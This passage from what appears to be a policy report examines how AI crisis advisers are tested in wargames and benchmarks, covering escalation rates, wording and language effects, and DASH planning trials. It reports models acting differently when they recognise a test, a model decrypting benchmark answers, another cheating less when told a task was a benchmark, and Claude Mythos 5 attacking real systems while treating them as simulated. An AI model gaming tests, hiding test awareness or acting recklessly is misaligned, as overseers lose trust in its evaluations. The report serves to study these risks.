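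Still, the rules don't explain everything, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini threatened cities in the same scenario.

RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes other, calmer simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining. In Payne's tournament, by contrast, every game had a winner, but his rules made that likely because territory decided any game that reached its last turn.

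### League and Dawson: peaceful until one side had an aim

League and Dawson, two analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, expected to see the same escalation and at first did not. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe three versions of a game between Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute:

- In the first, the players set their own goals. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but found a way to avoid war.
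- In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
- In the third, Red had the explicit aim of resolving the dispute on its own terms. This time the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come more from the aims a game sets than from the models. They acknowledge that this proves little. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways: the players began without specified goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They do not know which difference mattered.

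Their games suggest that the aim led to the escalation, because the players wrote their moves freely in all three versions and escalated only in the third. Hogan and Brennen's hawks fit this pattern, since they also wrote their own moves and went to war in 14 of 20 games. Neither result shows how a menu of moves affects a model, because none of these studies compared the same game with and without one. A menu made up mostly of attacks could well push a model towards attacking.

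Other researchers look for the cause in how the models were trained. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a reluctance to escalate that enough pressure can overcome. Panda and Reddie blame the texts that models learn from. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve but rather little about ending a war or living with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. These explanations are compatible with League and Dawson's, because a model could learn from such texts how leaders act when they must win, but act that way only in games where it is told that it must win.

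People escalate in simulations as well. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), six models and human participants worked through the same geopolitical scenarios. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and so did the humans, whose increase fell in the middle of the models' range. Some escalation is therefore a response to a worsening scenario and isn't evidence of a fault specific to machines.

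League and Dawson noticed another problem in a set of Napoleonic games. France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game, apparently because the model was reproducing history from its training data. A government that tests its system on famous crises could credit it with good judgement about the Cuban missile crisis, then discover too late that its answers came from accounts of how the crisis ended.

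### Advice that changes with the country, the wording and the language

In a second group of studies, researchers ask models for advice instead of having them play through a game. One of the largest, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* from the Washington think tank CSIS and Scale AI, consists of 400 short scenarios, a quarter of them about escalation, each with two or three possible answers. The researchers put different countries into the same scenarios and collected 66,473 responses. On the two-answer escalation questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17 percent of the time and a small Llama model about 45 percent.

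Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues report in *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (latest version May 2026) that DeepSeek V3, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small Llama model gave significantly more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All of these models date from around 2024, so the ranking is a poor guide to the models a government would buy now.

Much of the same team then tested newer models on nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. The model had to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

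Each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers about escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common. Among all the models, two Chinese ones had the lowest and highest combined shares of nuclear threats and use, with 8 percent of answers for ERNIE and 23 percent for GLM.

CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, an earlier summary of this work from May 2026, reported that DeepSeek recommended nuclear use more than 10 percent of the time. That version covered seven models and the published one covers eight, so the test changed in at least that respect. The published figures are better documented, but a drop from over 10 percent to under 2 percent is a reason not to base policy on any single number from such a test.

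Jensen and colleagues deliberately varied which country was asking for advice. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This gap could reflect bias or real differences in doctrine. By contrast, CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* had reported in 2025 that models were more willing to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. The two tests used different models, scenarios and options, and one or more of these differences apparently changed which countries received more escalatory advice.

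Second, they added sentences saying that the country's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. The effect was fairly small for such a strong hint. When the text mentioned a strategic strike, nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

Models also gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. This figure makes the models look less consistent than they were, because even a model that gave its most common answer 84 percent of the time would give it in all five runs only about 42 percent of the time. More worryingly, on 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

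The list of options may also have shaped the results. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 percent of answers about escalation and 39 percent of answers on other subjects. The models usually then proposed a mixture of the listed options, or one of them with conditions, so the list lacked detail more than it lacked whole choices.

Wording had a larger effect in a game about pressure on Greenland. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models chose escalatory actions 10.7 percent of the time with neutral wording. Wording that stressed coercion raised the rate to 28.6 percent, and wording that stressed a basic norm of international law brought it down to 10.9 percent.

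*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) ran the same simulated crisis in different languages. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a struggle with a rival that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt said that the country's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics. In a version where the country was certain to win without a nuclear strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended one in 40 percent of the English runs, but in none of the 30 Japanese runs. Gemini Pro 3.1's rate fell from 53 percent in English to 13 percent in Japanese. Several other models recommended a strike nearly every time in every language.

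Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language in which the model reasoned, again with Claude Sonnet and the certain winner:

| | Model reasons in English | Model reasons in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt in English** | 93% | 37% |
| **Prompt in Japanese** | 80% | 7% |

Most of the difference came from the language the model reasoned in. Its reasoning in Japanese often mentioned the harm a strike would do to people, which came up less often in English.

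The 93 percent in the first cell comes from the same English prompt that had produced 40 percent, plus an instruction to do all the analysis in English. Officials might add such an instruction without considering its effect, yet it more than doubled the rate of recommended strikes. Japanese is not a general remedy. In French, Claude Sonnet also stopped recommending the unnecessary strike, but Gemini Pro recommended it every time.

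### The same model in three different games

Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended a nuclear strike in 93 to 100 percent of Touchent's runs and in under 2 percent of its answers about escalation in the nuclear benchmark. In Payne's games, it reached the level of a tactical strike in one of the six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. Payne's figures cover whole games, in which a model has many chances to escalate. The other two studies count single answers, so their figures can be compared directly with each other.

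Each of these numbers measures how GPT-5.2 behaved in a particular game, and the model has no "escalation rate" apart from such a game. Touchent told the model to win and removed all risk of retaliation, while Jensen and colleagues offered milder options in more varied crises. When a vendor reports that its system recommended restraint in 98 percent of simulated crises, officials should ask what aim, options and wording the system was given, and what happened when testers changed them.

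The scores also do not measure whether the advice was good. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), from the researchers behind the CSIS project, acknowledges that foreign policy often has no objectively correct answer and does not claim to measure accuracy. Restraint can be the wrong choice, as GPT-5.2's string of defeats in Payne's open-ended games suggests. A government needs to know how often a model's advice fails, and an escalation rate does not measure that.

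### Playing a leader and advising one

The model's role in the simulation also matters. The most alarming headlines came from studies in which the model played a leader, and the game proceeded from its decisions. Crisis-advice AI makes recommendations to a human leader, who can reject them.

| Study | The model's job | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogan and Brennen | Plays a leader | The aims of both sides | Armed conflict in 1 game of 20, or in 14 |
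| Payne | Plays a leader | Deadline and scenario | GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 1 game of 6, or in 8 of 8 |
| League and Dawson | Plays a leader | The aim of one side | A way out, or nuclear use |
| *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* | Plays a government | Wording | Escalation in 10.7% of actions, or in 28.6% |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Advises a leader | Wording, with the same meaning | Different plans |
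| Jensen and colleagues | Advises a leader | Country advised | Nuclear options in 10% of answers, or in 31% |
| Touchent | Advises a leader | Language of reasoning | Strikes in 93% of runs, or in 37% |

Rivera and colleagues also tested models as leaders, and Lamparth and colleagues had models stand in for the expert players. The CSIS foreign-policy benchmark instead tested the advice models give.

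Neither kind of study fully tests an adviser. Payne's models played against a responsive rival for dozens of turns but advised nobody. Touchent's and Jensen's models gave advice only once, and no rival reacted to it. A proper test would have the system advise a decision-maker, either a person or another model, over many turns against a rival played by a second team.

Snow Globe can be set up that way, and the CIA has tried something close to it. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in April 2025 in which six people each had an AI assistant. The players used the assistants to compare courses of action, among other things. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested an option they had not considered, and all of them thought the assistant seemed accurate. This suggests that they trusted the assistants,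 but the game did not measure whether the assistants were accurate enough to justify that trust.

The players could also pick an assistant's temperament, from "Pacifist" to "Aggressor". When one player asked the Aggressor for military options, it gave a detailed list of aggressive strategies. A minister who likes bold plans could choose an assistant set to favour them and mistake its agreement for independent advice.

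Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever play wargames as people do, because people have grudges and preferences and forget things, while a model draws on far more information than even a well-informed official. Like Panda and Reddie's similar objection, this counts against using a model to play a rival admiral more than against testing one as an adviser.

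### A test that varies the game on purpose

League and Dawson propose an experiment to settle their question. It would keep the scenario and model version fixed and vary whether the players have a set aim and whether they choose from a menu. They expect a few hundred runs to be enough. A government could test its own AI adviser in a similar way.

For the seized ship, the organisers might prepare two settings for each of four features:

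- **Aim:** the brief states no aim, or it tells the system to recover the ship and crew on the government's terms.
- **Options:** the system writes its own plan, or it picks one from a list of ten.
- **Wording:** the brief is neutral, or it warns that backing down will ruin the government's credibility.
- **Language:** the system reasons in English, or in the rival's language.

Combining the four features in every possible way gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of the exercise, and 25 runs of each make 400 in total. Every run helps answer all four questions, because each feature, such as the aim or the list, is present in 200 runs and absent from the other 200. Comparing two groups of 200 gives a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points. Four separate experiments with the same precision would need 1,600 runs.

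The organisers could then count how often the system recommends opening fire. Suppose they got these invented results, with 100 runs in each cell:

| | System writes its own plan | System picks from a list |
|---|---|---|
| **No stated aim** | 4% | 6% |
| **Told to recover the ship on the government's terms** | 7% | 35% |

Here the aim and the list each have little effect alone, but together they are dangerous. Organisers who started from the calmest version and changed one feature at a time would have seen 6 percent and 7 percent and concluded that the system was steady. This is the main reason to test combinations of features.

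All 400 runs would still concern one ship, and so one family of scenarios. Running each version of 25 different crises once would also take 400 runs, and would show whether the pattern holds more widely. Running each version five times would take 2,000 runs and would also show how often the system contradicts itself. This is feasible with software, since League and Dawson expect hundreds of games to take hours. The organisers would have to repeat the test for every new version of the model, and would still have to consider whether the system behaves differently because it recognises a test.

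Exercises should also reproduce the conditions of the real event, even if the results look bad. In the seized-ship example, the ministers have a clear aim and a three-hour deadline, and frightened officials will write the prompt. These conditions are closer to Payne's deadline games than to a calmly worded question with five options. Staff can easily solve part of the problem by writing and testing a standard prompt in peacetime, so that nobody has to improvise the wording during the crisis.

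Staff could do some of this checking within the three hours. They could ask the system the same question ten times, in several wordings and two languages, and compare the answers. If it recommends the blockade six times and the helicopter raid four times, it favors the blockade only weakly. Even ten identical answers would not show that the advice is sound. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent advice about escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

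## Whether models act the same when they know it is a test

Some of the models in these experiments may have recognised that they were being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model then behaves differently. It matters because an exercise validates a system only if the system would give the same advice in a real crisis. The failure limits calculated from 60 clean exercises were based on the assumption that it would.

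Human staff also know when they are in an exercise, and some take risks they would avoid in a real crisis, but their commanders know this and can allow for it. Officers also have many signs that a crisis is real, such as cancelled leave and frightened colleagues. An AI system receives text and data that look much the same in both cases, so it may have to infer from the wording of a prompt whether the crisis is real, and nobody can be sure what it inferred.

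### One added sentence

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, measured how much a single cue can change a model's answers. The prompt asked each model to act as the leader of a country deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. It gave five forecasts, each either low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. This produced 32 scenarios. The model answered each with a number from 0 (definitely no war) to 100 (definitely war).

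Twenty models from 13 developers, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, judged each of 32 scenarios ten times as written and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. This produced 12,800 judgements.

The sentence cut the average willingness to start the war from 20.72 to 7.29. Every model's average fell, by 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which ended almost at zero.

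The sentence lowered the scores and also changed the decision rule, meaning how much each fact counted. A government could correct for lower scores alone, because an adviser that scored every military option 13 points lower in exercises would still rank the options in the same order. The table shows how far the score moved, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), when each factor went from low to high. Chupilkin calculated these figures separately with and without the sentence, so the general fall in scores does not affect them.

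| Factor | Direction | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | Towards war | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Domestic support | Towards war | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Civilian victims | Against war | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Military victims | Against war | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | Against war | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Without the sentence, the chance of success was the largest factor for 17 of the 20 models. With the sentence, civilian victims became the largest factor for nine of those 17, mostly because success counted for less. The small rise in the weight of civilian victims could be due to chance, and soldiers' deaths and economic cost also counted for less.

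A change like this can reverse a ranking. Suppose two wars are alike except that the first would probably succeed but kill many civilians, while the second would probably fail and kill few. The table implies that the first war scores 0.33 higher on average (1.14 − 0.81) without the sentence and 0.09 lower, close to a tie, with it. In the seized-ship example, a system might therefore prefer the blockade in every exercise but the helicopter raid in a real crisis, and ministers could not predict the switch by applying a fixed correction to the exercise results.

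Chupilkin cautions that the cue was unusually direct, the task was stylised, and "high" casualties could mean any number. The results show that the models reacted to the sentence, but they are not evidence of deception. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of "tested" from that of "human values", and a model might have taken the sentence as an instruction to weigh those values. The 13-point difference does not measure the gap between behaviour in a test and in reality, because the prompt without the sentence still asked for a war decision as a single number, and some models may have recognised that version as a test too.

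### How often models recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model from each of the three big US developers in the study did better than its predecessors. Those newest models, which include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, now have successors that are probably even better at telling tests from real use.

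The models also often mistook real use for a test. In one part of the study, which used real coding sessions, about half of their answers made this mistake.

These scores measure models' ability to recognise a test when researchers ask them outright. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking does not reveal whether a model had recognised the test while answering the original prompt. Anthropic tries to measure that by examining signals inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43 percent of its automated behaviour audits, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the US level within a few months,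 according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

Staff cannot rely on a model's answers to reveal whether it has detected a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six openly available models to tell test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 94 percent of each model's answers contained no hint that it had detected a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use a certain notation more often in tests. The models still did so after the researchers removed every remark about being tested from the models' reasoning.

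A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't recognized one. Frequent remarks about being tested are a serious warning, though, and Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

### Whether recognition changes the answer

The most relevant evidence is a paper from OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). It compared how six models handled a warning, restriction or obstacle during long tasks, in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better there. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was for.

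Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompts. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered the rate. This may explain Chupilkin's result, since his sentence mentioned a purpose as well as a test.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found something similar in Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the prompt as a test of its boundaries. A crisis-advice model might likewise recommend the protest if it interpreted the exercise as a test of restraint, and the raid if it interpreted it as a test of resolve.

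Some newer models may behave differently simply because they are told that a task is a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line to say that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative and concerns a single task, but it suggests that a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

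Recognising a test can also have little effect on a model's behaviour, or a harmful effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it studied behaviour in depth in just one model. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. Ministers therefore cannot assume that a system is most cautious during exercises.

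A capable model can also exploit a test it recognises. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. Organisers who reuse a published wargame should assume a system with web access could find the umpire's notes.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

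Models can also mistake a real situation for a test, and this has already caused harm. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its environment as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer evidence, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

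Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no attempt to conceal it. It suspects that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training is simulated. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

Although these models were carrying out attacks and a crisis adviser only makes recommendations, developers who train an adviser on thousands of invented crises could give it the same habit. It might then treat the real seizure as one more scenario and recommend a gamble, and its explanation might not reveal this. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1 percent when it could.

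### Running the same exercise with and without a label

The easiest remedy is the one Chupilkin recommends, which is to compare openly labelled tests with less obvious ones. Organisers who already vary the aim, options, wording and language of an exercise could add the label as a fifth feature. That doubles the number of versions from 16 to 32, but at 13 runs each this is only 416 runs, 208 with the label and 208 without. Some labels should also name a purpose for the test, such as restraint or resolve, because the supposed purpose seems to matter so much.

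A large difference between labelled and unlabelled runs would show that the system's exercise results depend on the label. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because the system may have recognised the unlabelled runs as tests too. To check, organisers could mix records of those runs with records of real staff work and ask the system to tell them apart, as Li and colleagues did. If it can't when asked, it probably doesn't unprompted. This assumes that the system answers honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested.

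### Exercises that look like live work

Organisers could go further and make the exercise indistinguishable from real work by sending reports in the usual format and at the usual pace, with the errors and duplicates that real reports contain. Adding more realistic detail may help little. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. For the seized ship, a perfect cargo list might matter less than whether a cabinet would really ask an AI system that question.

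Testers have to invent less if they replay real events. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's method for doing this. Developers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model respond from the same starting point. A government could do the same with the reports its staff received during a past incident. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally cannot see such data because the conversations are private. Crisis files are even more secret, so few independent auditors could check the results.

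There is some evidence that realistic tests are worth the effort. OpenAI built tests from failures in real use, and improving a model on those tests also made it behave more safely in production.

Disguising an exercise also has dangers. An officer who sees a false report of a seizure in a live channel may act on it. A system with web access will find that no newspaper mentions the ship, and cutting off its access gives it a different clue that the crisis isn't real. Training a system on disguised exercises also gives it good reason to suspect that a real crisis is an exercise, which could make Mythos 5's mistake more likely.

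### Sealed advice during real crises

Silent parallel running would avoid the need for disguise, because the crisis would be real. It could work like this:

1. In peacetime, officials choose the model version, write the prompt and agree on how they will score the advice.
2. When a crisis begins, staff give the system the same reports that the human advisers receive, at the same moment.
3. The system writes its recommendations and forecasts. A records officer stores them with the time, and nobody involved in the decision can read them.
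4. After the crisis, analysts open the file. They compare the forecasts with events and have specialists judge the recommendations.

The prompt must be the one leaders would use when they actually need advice. Telling the system that nobody will read its advice until later could lead it to treat a real crisis as a test.

The arrangement needs secure computers and people to run them at the busiest time. The political risks may be greater. The sealed file might contain a warning that would have saved lives, and an inquiry could later ask why nobody had opened it. If a minister opens it, the advice can influence the decision, which ends the test.

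Building a track record from real crises is also slow. A government that faced three serious crises a year would have nine results after three years. Even if the model succeeded in all nine, the government could only conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate was below about 28 percent. The developer would have replaced the model by then. Staff could save the reports from each crisis and replay them with every new version, but a newer model may have learned from its training data how the crisis ended.

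Even a good sealed record would leave part of the adviser's job untested. Leaders who actually use a system ask follow-up questions, object to its answers and add facts that no report contains, and a silent system never has to respond to them. Specialists would also have to judge the recommendations that differed from what the leaders did, without knowing how the rival would have reacted. Knowing how the crisis ended could bias their judgment, so they should write down their opinion of each plan before the outcome is clear, if the government can spare them.

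## Staff exercises that compare AI plans with human plans

Specialists can judge a plan more easily when they have another to compare it with. The US Air Force has run a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software teams quickly build planning tools. The Air Force then compares the tools' plans with those that military staff produce unaided. In the third experiment, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48 percent of the plans staff made unaided.

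### DASH-1 to DASH-3

The first sprint took place in Las Vegas in April 2025. Four companies and an Air Force coding team built tools that work out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable towards something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. American and Canadian air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, worked through a combat scenario unaided and then faced similar ones with the tools. In the Air Force's own account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that decisions took a seventh of the time with the tools. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions and made errors about as often as people did. Because the unaided scenario always came first, some of the improvement may have come from practice, which the exercise could have checked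 by having half the crews start with the tools.

Six companies and one Air Force team took part in DASH-2, a summer 2025 experiment in choosing the best available weapon for a target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software answered in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems within an hour. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to over 90.

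Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that September that human staff had written three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of a heat-seeking weapon chosen without regard to cloud cover, and contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of the press release.

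The two accounts are compatible, because software can match human accuracy and still write many bad plans if people do too. But the volume means that finding the faulty plans would take a long time. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of the 300 would be faulty, and an officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to check all 300.

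In DASH-3, in September 2025, seven software teams and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain produced complete courses of action for problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that human staff typically took around 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software could write a plan in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options met that standard.

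The Air Force has continued the series. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, told DefenseScoop after a May 2026 experiment that early trends again showed much faster decisions, though the analysis was unfinished. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes a July 2026 sprint on recommending actions against targets and writing courses of action. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that researchers measured the operators' workload. The results officials have described so far concern speed and workload, so the 2025 figures remain the main evidence on quality.

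### What the 97 percent figure shows

The 97 percent is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48 percent describes the human staff in general. Reporting only the best score overstates how good that tool is, because a top score is usually partly luck. Suppose seven tools each wrote a viable plan 80 percent of the time, and graders marked 20 plans from each. The highest of the seven scores would average 91 percent. With 200 plans from each tool, it would average about 84 percent.

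Luck is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 48 to 97 unless the graders marked very few plans, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many they marked. Organisers can remove the bias that comes from selecting the top scorer by choosing the winner on one set of problems and reporting its score on a fresh set. They should also publish the other tools' scores, because the tool a government buys may not be the best one.

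Ohlund listed several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. He had deliberately given the operators problems outside their normal training and an hour to solve them. One operator was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators and the software received the same briefing, about 20 pages with tables of missile and jammer performance, and the operators forgot parts of it under pressure. Coping with these conditions is a real advantage for the software, since crises also bring unfamiliar problems and too much to read. But experienced planners working in their own field might well have scored above 48 percent.

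The company with the winning tool had also cleaned the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could process them. Staff may not have time for that in a sudden crisis. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

DASH-3 also did little to test the weakness Claude had described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced its effects, such as an airfield closure. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense identifies the graders or says whether they knew which plans came from software.

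Still, the graders in DASH could answer their question, because a specialist can calculate after the exercise whether the aircraft had enough fuel, whether the jammer covered the radar and whether the tanker would have arrived in time. Parts of the seized-ship plan can be checked in the same way, including the frigates' route and how long they can stay at the harbour mouth. A good score in DASH is a reason to let software draft those parts.

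It provides very little guidance on whether to send the frigates, because that depends on whether the rival will back down, which a specialist can judge but not calculate.

### George Mason University's two games

The National Security Institute at George Mason University in Virginia has run two games in which a rival's intentions mattered more than fuel or range. The Taiwan Strait game took place in December 2023 and used GPT-4, which is now of historical interest. In the scenario, an American destroyer broke down in the strait and Chinese forces stopped other ships from helping it. A human committee and a committee played by GPT-4 handled the crisis separately, so GPT-4 never advised the human committee. Institute staff played China and responded to each committee in turn.

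The human committee threatened force, launched cyber operations and escorted merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 mostly sought talks and tried to limit the confrontation, unlike the models that escalated in some of the automated games. China's players backed down against the human committee, but against GPT-4 they attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan.

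The games are weak evidence that the human committee's approach would deter Beijing. There was only one game of each kind, and which committee looked wise depended on Americans' guesses about how Beijing would react. The National Security Institute acknowledges the risk of relying on such guesses, and also that the China team was not fully separated from the human committee's discussions. Its players may have taken the human threats more seriously because they had heard the people making them.

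The debriefing was more informative about AI as an adviser. Members of the human committee said they had missed some items on GPT-4's long list that they would probably have considered, and often adopted. But GPT-4 ignored some of the questions it was asked. A better design would give the model's advice to one human committee but not to another, and put China's players in a separate room where they could not tell which committee had the advice.

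The NATO Arctic game, played in November 2025 and published in June 2026, used an AI as the adversary. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries faced a version of ChatGPT playing Russia. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. This split the players between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument.

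The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia then judged how realistic the AI had been. They recognised its mixture of legal claims and deniable pressure, but thought it too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or a wildly disproportionate move, partly because the designers' instructions penalised escalation.

Some of the AI's mistakes were plain. The Latvian attaché noticed that it had based a "scientific safety zone" on a maritime convention that provides for no such thing. It also offered Poland favourable terms for liquefied gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. Anyone with the right knowledge can check such points, but nobody in the room could establish whether Moscow would have behaved as the AI did. The exercise had to rely on the specialists' opinions, which differed widely on some matters. The National Security Institute accepts that confirming the accuracy of such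 behaviour "remains inherently difficult".

### The Mindgame tournament

A larger contest between people and AI began on 1 December 2026 and runs until 1 April 2027, so it has no results yet. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes the plan for service members, government civilians and defence contractors to play online through Marine Corps University, in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Their AI opponent, from the company Strategy Robot, uses game theory to generate and adapt its plans. A language model helps the players review their games afterwards.

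Mindgame could avoid two weaknesses of the George Mason games. Many people can play the same AI, and simulation software works out the battles, so the result need not depend on a panel's opinion, though it will depend on the simulation's accuracy. Players apply to take part and compete for prizes, so they may be keener wargamers than the average staff officer. Even a decisive victory for the AI would mainly show that it can fight a simulated battle, whereas ministers need advice on whether a battle will happen.

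### Dividing advice into parts that graders can judge

Pozniak and Sania (2026) explain in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that foreign policy has no answer key because governments keep some of their aims secret and deliberately mislead each other, and because officials want several things at once. If the crew comes home but the rival keeps the ship, for example, one minister may call the blockade a success while another calls it a humiliation.

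Researchers have published little on the problem. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 that evaluated AI on statecraft, either directly or through a stand-in such as the board game Diplomacy. Governments may have secret evaluations that such a search would miss.

Pozniak and Sania propose dividing the work into small tasks. For each one, testers would state what they can score directly, what experts must judge and what the test cannot resolve. Applied to the seized ship, this might look as follows:

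| Part of the advice | How to grade it |
|---|---|
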